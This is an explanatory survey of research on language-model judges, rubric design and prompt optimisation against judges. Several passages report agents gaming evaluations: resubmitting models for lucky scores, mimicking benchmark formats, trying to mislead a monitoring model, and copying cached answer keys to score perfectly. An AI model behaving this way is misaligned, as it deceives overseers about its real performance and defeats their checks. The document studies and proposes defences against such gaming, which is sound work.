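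A simple example shows how the self-preference term works. Judge A scores model A at 7 and model B at 5.5, while judge B scores the same answers at 5.5 and 5. Both judges prefer model A, but judge A is more lenient and its gap between the models is one point larger. That extra point could come from either judge favouring its own model. Human grades of the same answers can help show which judge is doing so.

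Huang and colleagues compared real judges in this way. Claude Opus 4.6 gave every model a lower violation rate than GPT-5.4 did, and the difference was 5.6 points larger for Anthropic's models than for others. But the two judges also differed more on well-behaved models from other companies, which explains part of the 5.6 points. About four points remained for the Claude Opus models. A self-preference term can therefore include other differences between judges if the analysis doesn't account for them.

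Dubois and colleagues also estimate each grader's length preference separately, so researchers can check whether the judge rewards length more than people do.

In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests that the graders could not agree. Agreement rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's overall leniency, because the graders had differed mostly in how high they scored. All the data are simulated, so the paper shows that the method can find such biases but not how large they are in real judges.

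### Improving conduct scores automatically

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when AI agents try to improve models' conduct scores. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small open models to avoid ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Some benchmarks used fixed rules for scoring, and others used judges to grade single answers or whole conversations.

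For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

They then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. If the score on any benchmark fails to improve, the geometric mean is zero. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy scores, typically about 150.

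Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. For deception, the agents worked on parts of the MASK benchmark, and the held-out benchmark was DeceptionBench, which gives models different reasons to deceive. For power seeking, it was a set of unseen text adventure games. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

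The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so those benchmarks became a validation set. For a final test they ran Petri, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, and models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure. The gains are therefore unlikely to be specific to the original benchmarks. But Claude models proposed the methods, ran the audits and scored them, so a check against human labels would make the result more convincing.

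Some agents tried to game the scores. A monitoring model searched the records of all 1,601 methods, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full, confirming 39 cases (2.4%). An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) sorts them into three overlapping groups. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. Only one case, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and none became a reported method. The monitor may have missed other cases.

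All ten reported methods also reduced the ability to follow precise instructions, which the conduct scores didn't measure. For five of them, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues had set up a check to reject methods that damaged general abilities, but with only 200 test prompts it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

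## Experiments on writing and fitting the rubric

The simplest way to build a judge is to write a rubric by hand and give it to an ordinary language model. A model can also draft the rubric, or split an existing one into smaller criteria for the judge to check separately. If people have already graded some outputs, the developer can show the judge a few of them as examples, or have a program rewrite the rubric until the judge's verdicts match people's grades. With enough graded outputs, the developer can train the judge's weights. The more elaborate methods take more work and often more data, but they don't reliably produce a better judge.

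### Hand-written and model-drafted rubrics

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an expert at Microsoft Research designed a judge for agents that operate websites. Over three weeks and 32 experiments, the expert raised the judge's agreement with human labels from almost nothing to a kappa of about 0.7. An AI research agent that started from scratch took about a day and stalled at about 0.55. It made small, cautious edits and missed the structural changes that had helped the expert most. When the agent started from the expert's best version, however, it improved the judge further. Automatic search therefore seems better at tuning a good design than at finding one. These kappas are probably a little high, because human labels also guided the experiments.

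In this system a model drafts a new rubric for each task. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the expert's gains to better rubrics. Early drafts often contained "phantom criteria", requirements that were not in the task. For the career question, a phantom criterion might require a list of named training courses, and a good reply without one would lose points. When a single call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, the model also invented criteria to fit what the agent had done. The expert fixed this by having the model write the rubric before it saw the run.

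*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a baseline that works the same way. A model reads only the request, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and writes four to seven questions that a judge can check one at a time. Rubrics drafted like this are still worse than human ones. When judges in *RubricBench* (2026) chose the better of two responses, they matched human preferences less often with their own rubrics than with human-written ones. Giving the models more computing time didn't close the gap.

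Rubrics written by people have faults too, especially in their weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The correlation averaged only about 0.2. It was negative in 10 rubrics, where criteria the panel rated less necessary tended to earn more points.

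Developers can look for bad criteria without collecting human labels by checking where several judges disagree. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from three companies grade news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies. An editor model then rewrote the clauses that had split the judges most, without seeing any human labels. On the summaries, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.07, while rewriting the same number of other clauses had little effect. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Judges can converge on a reading of the rubric that people don't share, so a developer needs an outside standard to know whether a rewrite has helped.

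### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods for RAND, an American research organisation. They used four sets of outputs that experts had scored: 235 school essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques, and 70 transcripts of agents ordering DNA from a supplier. The methods were:

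- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score in one call.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the judge answers yes or no to each item on an expert's list in a separate call, and a program adds up the answers.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and a program finds the weights that best fit a set of example answers.
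- **Prompt search:** DSPy, a toolkit for optimising prompts, looks for the wording with the lowest error on example answers.

The main result is that a single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scoring scale, but the baseline judges also used a single rubric and differed only in the model. On the harmful requests, the baseline was Prometheus, an open model trained specifically for grading. Its error was 0.35, against 0.10 for GPT-4.1. On the DNA orders, the baseline was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. These figures show that stronger models grade better, but not that a single rubric is better than the other four methods.

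The evidence for that comes from comparing methods on the same model. These are the errors for GPT-4.1, where lower is better:

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
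| Prompt search | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Dev and colleagues tested five models on each dataset. The single rubric had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Decomposition did worse than the single rubric in all ten combinations where they tried it, and prompt search did worse in 19 of 20.

Decomposition probably failed partly because the scores it had to reproduce did not come from adding up separate criteria. The experts had given each essay one overall grade, and the score for a harmful request was the sum of three people's grades of 0 or 1. There was therefore no reason to expect a weighted sum of six or nine machine-written subcriteria to match either score.

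The example answers were also artificial. GPT-4.1 wrote answers intended to deserve a particular score, another model graded them, and the pipeline kept only those where the two scores matched. This filter tends to remove borderline answers, where a judge most needs guidance. Decomposition and prompt search both relied on these examples, and Dev and colleagues think both overfitted to them. After prompt search, four of the five models had exactly the same error on the DNA orders, probably because the new prompt made them all give the same scores, perhaps even one score for every transcript. The study is therefore good evidence against tuning a judge on invented examples, but weak evidence against tuning it on real ones.

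The list of items is closer to ordinary rubric grading, because experts wrote the items. On the biology answers, using the list reduced the error of the three smaller models, for example from 0.175 to 0.148 for GPT-4o mini, but slightly increased the error of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be noise. Han and Kim cite earlier work by Huynh and colleagues in which grading each criterion in a separate call tended to help. RAND's advice to use a single rubric by default seems reasonable when the goal is one overall grade, but less so for long checklists.

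Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people who weren't experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the biology answers. Measured against the experts' scores, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the assistants' on the essays, a statistically significant difference, and 1.5 points lower on biology, which wasn't significant. GPT-4.1 also cost less than a thousandth as much. With three graders per task, this is only a pilot, and it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 can replace the experts.

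### Graded examples, finer scales and trained judges

Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric to test the effect of giving a judge graded examples, using 1,240 students' answers to college chemistry questions and 27 yes-or-no criteria. On the test portion, Gemini 3 Flash got 78.0% of verdicts right without examples and 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 of the 819 verdicts but made 32 others wrong. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that other researchers had trained on graded answers to these questions, got 86.8%. Training can work very well when there are many graded answers to the same questions. Prometheus, by contrast, was a general-purpose grader built on a model that was already weak by the time of RAND's study.

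No setting in Autorubric helped every judge. On a set of chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy by 2.7 points but raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 2.1. The choice of judge mattered far more, with accuracy of 60% for Gemini 3 Flash, 51% for GPT-5.4 nano and 19% for Llama. A panel of all three did worse than Gemini alone. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each configuration only once, and a model wrote the reference labels, so the small differences mean little.

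Judges also tend to match people better when there are fewer possible grades. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with people, measured by macro-F1, was about 20 points higher when judges could only mark each criterion as met or not met than when they could also give partial credit. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade short science answers. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and its kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Some drop in accuracy is inevitable with more labels, but the lower kappa suggests that the finer distinctions were also harder for the judge. However, yes-or-no grading can give a nearly complete answer the same verdict as an empty one.

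Labels can also correct for differences between human graders. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a judge answers eight questions about a conversation, and a small neural network learns to predict from the answers the overall score a particular person would give. This helps when one person rarely gives the top score and another gives it often, but the network needs past grades from each person.

### RubricForge

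Quinn and colleagues call their method of fitting a rubric to known outcomes RubricForge. The agent and the judge were the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge's weights stayed fixed throughout. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the method had these steps:

1. The researchers collected 173 transcripts, each with a success or failure label from the program that checks the database. They split them by task into 85 for fitting, 26 for validation and 62 for the test.
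2. The search started from a generic hand-written rubric in the style of G-Eval, which also served as the baseline.
3. The judge graded a batch of four fitting transcripts with the current rubric.
4. A model read the rubric, the transcripts that the judge had got wrong and their true outcomes. It then wrote a new rubric, with instructions to describe evidence visible in a transcript instead of mentioning the label.
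5. Steps 3 and 4 repeated, using GEPA's search, for about 200 judging calls in total. The rubric with the most correct verdicts on the validation transcripts won.
6. The researchers froze the winning rubric and ran it once on the 62 test transcripts, without access to the database.

The winning rubric had five criteria: the agent authenticates the customer, verifies the order, fulfils the request with the customer's confirmation, uses its tools without errors and communicates clearly. The judge graded 20 of the 26 validation transcripts correctly with this rubric, compared with 17 with the starting rubric. But 22 of the transcripts were failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have graded 22 correctly.

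The test set contained 10 successes and 52 failures, and gave these results:

| Judge | Successes passed | False passes | False fails | Failures failed | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricForge | 2 | 6 | 8 | 46 | 77% | 0.09 |
| Generic rubric | 2 | 9 | 8 | 43 | 73% | 0.03 |
| Generic rubric with four examples | 3 | 17 | 7 | 35 | 61% | −0.02 |
| Always "fail" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 52 | 84% | 0 |

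Fitting the rubric reduced false passes from 9 to 6 of the 52 failures, while false fails stayed at 8. Quinn and colleagues describe this as "roughly half as often", but it is a third fewer. The two judges disagreed on only three transcripts, and RubricForge was right on all three (p = 0.248). With three disagreements, an exact version of the test they used, McNemar's test, can't give a p-value below 0.25, so this experiment could not have shown a significant difference. Quinn and colleagues argue that the test had enough power because it detected that the judge with four examples was worse. That doesn't follow, because the test depends on how many transcripts two judges disagree about, and that judge made many more mistakes.

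Always answering "fail" gives the highest accuracy in the table, 84%, because 52 of the 62 runs failed. Its kappa is 0 because the agreement expected by chance is also 84%. RubricForge agreed on 77% of runs, compared with 75% expected by chance.

The judge also gave each run a score from 0 to 1. The AUC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.485 for RubricForge and 0.500 for the generic rubric. Chance is 0.5, so neither set of scores separated successes from failures on this benchmark.

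In one of the three transcripts that RubricForge caught, the booking tool returned an error because the payment total was wrong, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. RubricForge correctly failed the run, but the main criterion it cited was customer authentication, which seems to have little to do with the payment. Quinn and colleagues present readable reasons as an advantage of fitting text instead of weights, but this example suggests that those reasons can be wrong even when the verdict is right.

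The results on WebShop, a simulated online shop with graded outcomes, were mixed. RubricForge ranked the outcomes slightly better than the generic rubric, with a Spearman correlation of 0.41 against 0.37, but its scores were further from the true ones. It passed 22 of the 47 failed runs, and the generic rubric passed 23. RubricForge's design is sensible, and using true outcomes avoids the problem that Han and Kim found. But it needs testing with a stronger judge and many more successful runs.

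### When false passes matter more than agreement

Quinn and colleagues argue that the false-pass rate is a better measure of a reward-free judge than overall agreement. Overall agreement is clearly a poor measure here, since the judge that fails everything ranks highest on it. But that judge also has the lowest possible false-pass rate, so the false-pass rate isn't enough on its own either.

A better approach is to give each kind of error a cost. Let a false pass cost F and a false fail cost f. On the 62 test runs, RubricForge's errors cost 6F + 8f, and failing every run costs 10f. RubricForge is cheaper only if

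6F + 8f < 10f, which means f > 3F

Using either judge would be better than rejecting every run only if a false fail did more than three times as much harm as a false pass. Quinn and colleagues believe false passes do more harm. If they are right, a developer would do better to reject every run.

For deployment, the more useful figure is the share of passed runs that really succeeded. For RubricForge this was 2 out of 8. Rosset and colleagues report that no judge exceeded 70% on this measure in AgentRewardBench, an earlier benchmark with over 1,300 expert-labelled runs. Their own judge passed only 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for one older judge and at least 45% for another. Their judge ran on a newer model than the older two, so the difference can't be attributed to its design alone.

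False fails matter more when a judge monitors agents as they work. If it keeps stopping runs that would have succeeded, people will learn to ignore it. *E-valuator* (2025) therefore prioritises avoiding false fails, and provides a statistical guarantee on how often a monitor flags a successful run.

Both errors harm training, especially when successes are rare. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task and one succeeds. At RubricForge's error rates, the judge would pass the successful attempt one time in five and an average of 1.7 of the 15 failures, so GRPO would mostly reinforce failures. If the judge failed all 16 attempts, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from its one success.

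Even a program that checks outcomes may fail good runs. In *Terminal-World* (2026), which builds training tasks for agents that use a command line, training worked less well when the researchers left out runs that their program had failed. Four judges read 300 of these runs and found that about 68% had completed the task. The program may have been too strict, so that leaving out those runs threw away good examples. But failed runs that looked successful could also have fooled the judges. The judges agreed well with each other (kappa 0.74), but it would take a sample of human verdicts to settle the question.

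### A common scale across questions

Comparing outputs side by side picks up small differences, but the resulting scores have no common scale across questions. The best of ten poor replies to one question can win its comparisons by as much as the best of ten excellent replies to another. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) use a short rubric to put the scores on a common scale. They tested it on document search, where the judge rates how well documents answer a query.

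The judge first compares documents for the same query in groups of ten. A Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to a chess rating system, turns these comparisons into a score for each document. The judge then answers five yes-or-no questions about every document, from whether it is on topic to whether it covers the topic in depth. Item response theory, a method for putting students who sat different exams on one scale, links the two:

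probability of a yes = σ(γ × (τ × score + α − β))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each criterion has a difficulty β and a sharpness γ, which are the same for every query. Each query has its own shift α and stretch τ, which the method chooses so that the comparison scores best predict the judge's yes-or-no answers.

For example, the criterion "directly answers the question" had a difficulty of 0.71 and a sharpness of 1.16. Suppose two documents both have a comparison score of 1, and τ is 1 for both queries. If α is 1 for the first query and −2 for the second, their calibrated scores are 2 and −1. The first document then has an 82% chance of meeting the criterion, and the second a 12% chance.

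To check the method, 46 paid annotators graded 2,268 documents without seeing the judge's scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. Calibration never changes the order of documents within a query, so this increase doesn't mean that the judge got better at choosing between two documents.

Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' questions resembled the rubric by design, which probably helped. The work came from Cohere, which sells two of the 14 search systems in the study. The method could help with rubric grading of chatbot answers, where developers often want one pass mark for many different requests. Nobody has shown yet that it works for this. It would matter less for GRPO, which compares only answers to the same request.

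### Refitting as feedback accumulates

A judge that matches people today may stop doing so when users start asking for different things. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift, and in *PromptOps* they tested whether repeated refitting can correct it. Their judges scored customer-service conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation on a scale from 1 to 5, in streams of 500 turns. After each turn, the system received the average human score. At six points in the stream, an optimiser used the feedback so far to rewrite the prompt or choose new examples. They also changed the mix of scores abruptly after turn 214.

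On one type of stream, with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, the refitted rubric's error was 58% lower than a fixed prompt's just before the change, but 12% higher just after it. After the next refit, the error was 11% lower than the fixed prompt's, and by the end of the stream it was 25% lower. The rubric had probably become too specific to the conversations before the change, although Kleinkop and colleagues say their experiments don't prove this.

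Choosing graded examples gave steadier results than rewriting the rubric. With Gemma 4 as the judge, it reduced the error by about 40% both just before and just after the change. The best method depended on the judge, so a team can't simply copy another team's choice.

Refitting whenever recent errors got too large also worked better than refitting on a fixed schedule. With the most responsive setting, the refitted rubric's average error fell from 0.53 to 0.47 points. This result depends on having a correct human score immediately after every turn, which few real systems have. If people scored only one turn in fifty, it would take 1,000 turns to collect the 20 scores the trigger relies on.

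Each refit also creates a new judge, so to compare scores from before and after a refit, a team must regrade the old outputs with the new judge.

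## Experiments that optimise prompts against a judge

An optimiser such as GEPA can rewrite a system's prompt until a fixed judge scores the system's outputs higher. The score can rise without the system getting better. The optimiser may copy the answers to its training questions into the prompt, which helps only with those questions. Or it may try several prompts and return the one that scored highest by chance.

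Anyone can find memorised answers by reading the prompt, but the only way to measure how much of its score was luck is to score it again on new tasks.

### The luckiest of several prompts

Suppose a team has a prompt and four rewrites of it, all equally good. On the same 24 validation tasks, each gives 12 good answers and 12 bad ones, so a perfect judge would score them all at 50%. But this judge gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong. It still passes 12 answers per prompt on average, because it wrongly passes as many bad answers as it wrongly fails good ones, but the count has a standard deviation of about two. The highest of four such counts is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning rewrite gets about 14 passes, or 58%, and the team reports a gain of eight points although the rewrite is no better than the original prompt.

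With sixteen rewrites the false gain would be about 14 points. With four rewrites and 500 validation tasks, it would be less than two.

Real rewrites do differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much a single choice among rewrites overstates the winner's gain on average:

overstatement = (1 − r) × s × κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewrites' measured gains, and r is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. κ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa) is the expected highest value among as many standard normal draws as there are rewrites, which is 1.03 for four. In the example r is 0, so the winner's whole lead is due to chance.

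Hu and Tang also measured the effect on tasks with answer keys, where the luck comes from which items are in the validation set and not from a judge. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions over many rounds. The final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items when the validation set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

GEPA also overstated its gains. With 16 validation items, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, when the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, it reported a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the reported and real gains were within three points of each other, but the prompts were no better.

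Sometimes luck is enough to explain the whole gain. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, using human labels to measure each prompt's accuracy on the identity group it handled worst. The best prompt beat the original by 1.9 points. If none of the 36 had been any better than the original, the top scorer would still have beaten it by 2.7 points on average, by chance.

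A stricter rule for accepting rewrites can filter out false improvements. In *PACE* (2026), small agents kept every change that raised a score on a small development set, and 30% to 100% of the changes they kept were not real improvements. Applying a statistical test before accepting each change cut this share to about zero. However, Hu and Tang found that strict tests can do more harm than good. With 16 items, requiring statistical significance lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on TREC, because the test also rejected good rewrites.

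Scoring the original and final prompts on 64 items that had not been used in selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still typically off by about six points. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue for instead reporting the score a team should expect if it ran the whole optimisation again and deployed the resulting prompt. That score is more useful to someone who plans to use the same optimiser on a new system.

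The gap between validation and test gains doesn't measure luck alone, though, because one set of tasks may leave more room for improvement than the other. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) ran 45 optimisations on five datasets. Validation gains were 7.7 points larger than test gains on an instruction-following dataset, but 2.7 points smaller on both mathematics datasets.

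### A research agent graded on its citations

Lumer and colleagues looked for both memorisation and luck in a research agent that answers questions by writing a report with citations. In the agent, an orchestrator plans the work and writes the report, and a researcher searches a fixed collection of news articles. Both ran on GPT-5.4, and GEPA used GPT-5.5 to rewrite their prompts.

The score for a report is

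score = correct × (0.25 × links + 0.30 × relevance + 0.30 × support + 0.15 × numbering)

"Correct" is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. The next three terms are the shares of citations whose link works, whose source is relevant to the claim, and whose source supports the claim. A program checks the links and numbering, and language-model judges assess relevance and support. For example, a correct, properly numbered report with ten citations scores 0.765 if nine have working links, eight are relevant and five support their claims.

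The score separates relevance from support because research agents often cite real pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that over 94% of the strongest models' links worked, but only 39% to 77% of their claims were accurate when checked against the source.

The 24 training tasks covered 12 topics, the 24 validation tasks another 12, and the 500 test tasks another 254. In the main run, GEPA produced six new prompt versions over 240 agent runs. The best raised the validation score by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On the test tasks, it raised the score by 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107), from 0.702 to 0.781. It did better than the original prompt on 287 test tasks and worse on 147.

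Lumer and colleagues then repeated the optimisation with two more random seeds.

| Run | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.107 | 0.106 |

The gain on the held-out test tasks was statistically significant in every run and was, on average, about half the validation gain. In the first run, most of the difference between the two gains (0.093) came from the winning prompt scoring higher on the validation tasks than on the test tasks. The other 0.030 came from the original prompt scoring lower on the validation tasks. With only 24 tasks and noisy judges, both could plausibly be due to luck.

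The new prompts required the agent to put the answer first, attach one claim to each citation, check that the page supports the claim and cite only pages in the collection. On a sample of 200 test tasks, the share of citations that the judge rated as supported rose from 53% to 62%. But putting the answer first sometimes led the agent to commit to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged. In that sample, the new prompts fixed 12 wrong answers and introduced 6 new ones.

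### Nearly half the prompt was an answer key

The winning prompts also contained lists of training questions with their answers and source addresses. These lists made up 52% of the words in the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the words in the researcher's.

The memorised answers in the winning prompt can't explain much of the validation gain, because the training and validation sets had no topics in common. To test whether the answers helped on the questions they did cover, Lumer and colleagues also ran the original and winning prompts on the 24 training questions. The winning prompt scored 0.090 higher, about the same gain as on the test tasks. The gain was 0.089 on the 12 questions from articles whose answers appeared in the prompt and 0.090 on the other 12. On 96 new questions about the same articles, the gain was smaller for articles with memorised answers in the prompt (0.071) than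 for the rest (0.154).

Lumer and colleagues conclude that the answer key gave no benefit. That is probably right here, but the test is small. If scores vary as much on the training questions as on the test tasks, the gain of 0.090 has a margin of about ±0.13, which doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit. Stronger evidence for their conclusion is that the agent answered 92% of the training questions correctly with both prompts. The original agent could already find nearly all the answers, so the key had little to add. An answer key might help a lot on questions the agent usually gets wrong.

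A more direct test would be to delete the key and run the shortened prompt on the training questions. Lumer and colleagues made such a prompt, which they call a hand-written recipe, but they ran it on 100 held-out tasks instead. It gained 0.047 over the original prompt, compared with 0.083 for the full winning prompt. They say the recipe captures most of the improvement, but the interval for its gain runs from −0.011 to 0.106, so 100 tasks weren't enough to show that it beat the original. The recipe is also GEPA's text with the answers removed, so the result doesn't show that a person could have written it without the search.

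### The feedback the optimiser receives

GEPA's rewriting model normally receives a score for each part of the citation grade, along with the judges' reasons for the weakest citations. To find out whether such detailed feedback matters, Lumer and colleagues ran the optimisation twice with each of four versions of the judge. They then graded all the resulting prompts with the standard judge on 120 held-out tasks.

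| What the judge returned | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback by dimension | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| The same, with only three score levels | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| The same, with each output scored three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| A single number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

Given only a score of "0.68", a rewriting model can't distinguish broken links from off-topic sources, so it makes sense that a single number worked worst. Lumer and colleagues call the detailed feedback "the causal ingredient" in gains that carry over to new tasks, but two runs per condition are weak evidence for that. With the single number, one run found no improvement and kept the original prompt, so the negative average comes from the other run, whose prompt scored about 0.04 worse. That difference could easily be noise on 120 tasks. The result does suggest that a single number gives the optimiser little useful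 information. It doesn't show whether the separate scores or the written reasons matter more, because the single number seems to have replaced both.

Scoring each output three times didn't increase the held-out gain, though it made the two runs more alike. As with repeated votes on RuVerBench, repetition can't correct the judge's consistent mistakes. It also can't remove the luck of which 24 tasks end up in the validation set.

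### Checking the citation judges

Lumer and colleagues chose their judges using a companion benchmark, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight judges on 624 citations, many with deliberate errors. A panel of models proposed the correct labels and a person reviewed them. GPT-5-mini was the best judge of relevance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. For factual support, Lumer and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, which had the lowest kappa of the eight on that question, 0.58. But it did best on the cases where the panel had disagreed, and the eight judges' F1 scores on support were too close to separate statistically.

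One author labelled 48 of the optimised agent's citations from held-out tasks without seeing the judges' verdicts. The comparison with the judges covers 45 citations for support and 45 for relevance. The judges agreed with the author 80% of the time on support (kappa 0.60) and 78% of the time on relevance (kappa 0.23). They were too strict in all ten of their mistakes on relevance, but too lenient in seven of their nine on support, where they tended to accept sources that were on the right topic but didn't contain the specific fact.

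Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company, agreed with the author on 80% of the same support verdicts and 91% of the same relevance verdicts. When it regraded 12 test tasks, the winning prompt's gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. This suggests that the gain doesn't depend on OpenAI judges favouring OpenAI text. But with only 12 tasks, the margin of error is roughly ±0.2, so the regrade is weak evidence that the gain is real and doesn't show that it is larger than the original judges measured.

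### A prompt that copied the judge's wording

Some optimised prompts score well by exploiting a consistent mistake in the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an agent that had to flag faulty contract clauses and explain each fault. A judge compared its explanations with those written by a human reviewer, but gave too much weight to particular terms. A prompt optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at identifying faulty clauses.

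Wahi doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages. The compliance suites had at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13. No share of 13 cases comes to 80.0%, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases. The rise is large enough that the main point still holds, but its exact size isn't very informative.

A follow-up, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), compares this kind of exploit with those that arise from training a model or from picking its best outputs. A bad instruction in a shared prompt affects every later answer, but people can read it and restore the previous prompt, which is much harder with a change to a model's weights.

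### Tuning the judge instead

Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its instructions. The judge rated 54 software repositories from 1 to 5, and over six rounds Wahi counted how often its rating exactly matched a reference score.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
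| 3 | Limits on scores for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Only the last change helped. When a judge gives its score first, the explanation that follows can only justify a number it has already chosen. Wahi concludes more broadly that fixing the order of a judge's output works better than adding advice to its rubric.

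This evidence is suggestive at best. The last round matched the labels on 28 of the 54 repositories, compared with 23 in the previous round and 25 with the original rubric. Some of the gain may be luck, because this was the best of six rounds on the same repositories, each run once. Engineers had scored only 15 of the repositories. A model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39, so for most of the benchmark the figures measure agreement between two models.

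The judge's instructions also overfitted. With them, the judge reached 80% exact agreement on the small subset that Wahi used for tuning, but only 51.9% on all 54 repositories. Wahi describes the subset as 15 repositories in one place and as 10 cases in another. If it was the 15 repositories that engineers had scored, the judge matched 12 of those and only 16 of the other 39, and part of that drop could come from the change in who supplied the labels. RAND's prompt search also tuned a judge on too narrow a sample, and seemed to overfit to artificial examples.

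### Checks that a judge can't overrule

Wahi proposes using the judge only for advice and making final decisions by fixed rules. In one early run, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output and silently gave every repository a 3. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser chose the broken prompt. A simple check that the output still had the required format would have prevented this.

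The proposed system runs several such checks before it accepts a change:

- A change may normally include no more than two edits to the instructions and one new example.
- It may not tell the agent to read files, search the web or run commands.
- The prompt must still work and produce output in the same format.
- After the change, the pass rate on the training cases must not fall.

In suites of at least 20 cases, the system also sets some test cases aside at the start and shows the optimiser nothing about them. Agents work without access to files, because some had found cached answer keys and copied them. One agent scored 100% on 47 contract cases this way, but only 68.1% once it lost access. Wahi noticed the copying because the set contained a faulty case that no honest analysis could pass. The system now includes impossible cases on purpose, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

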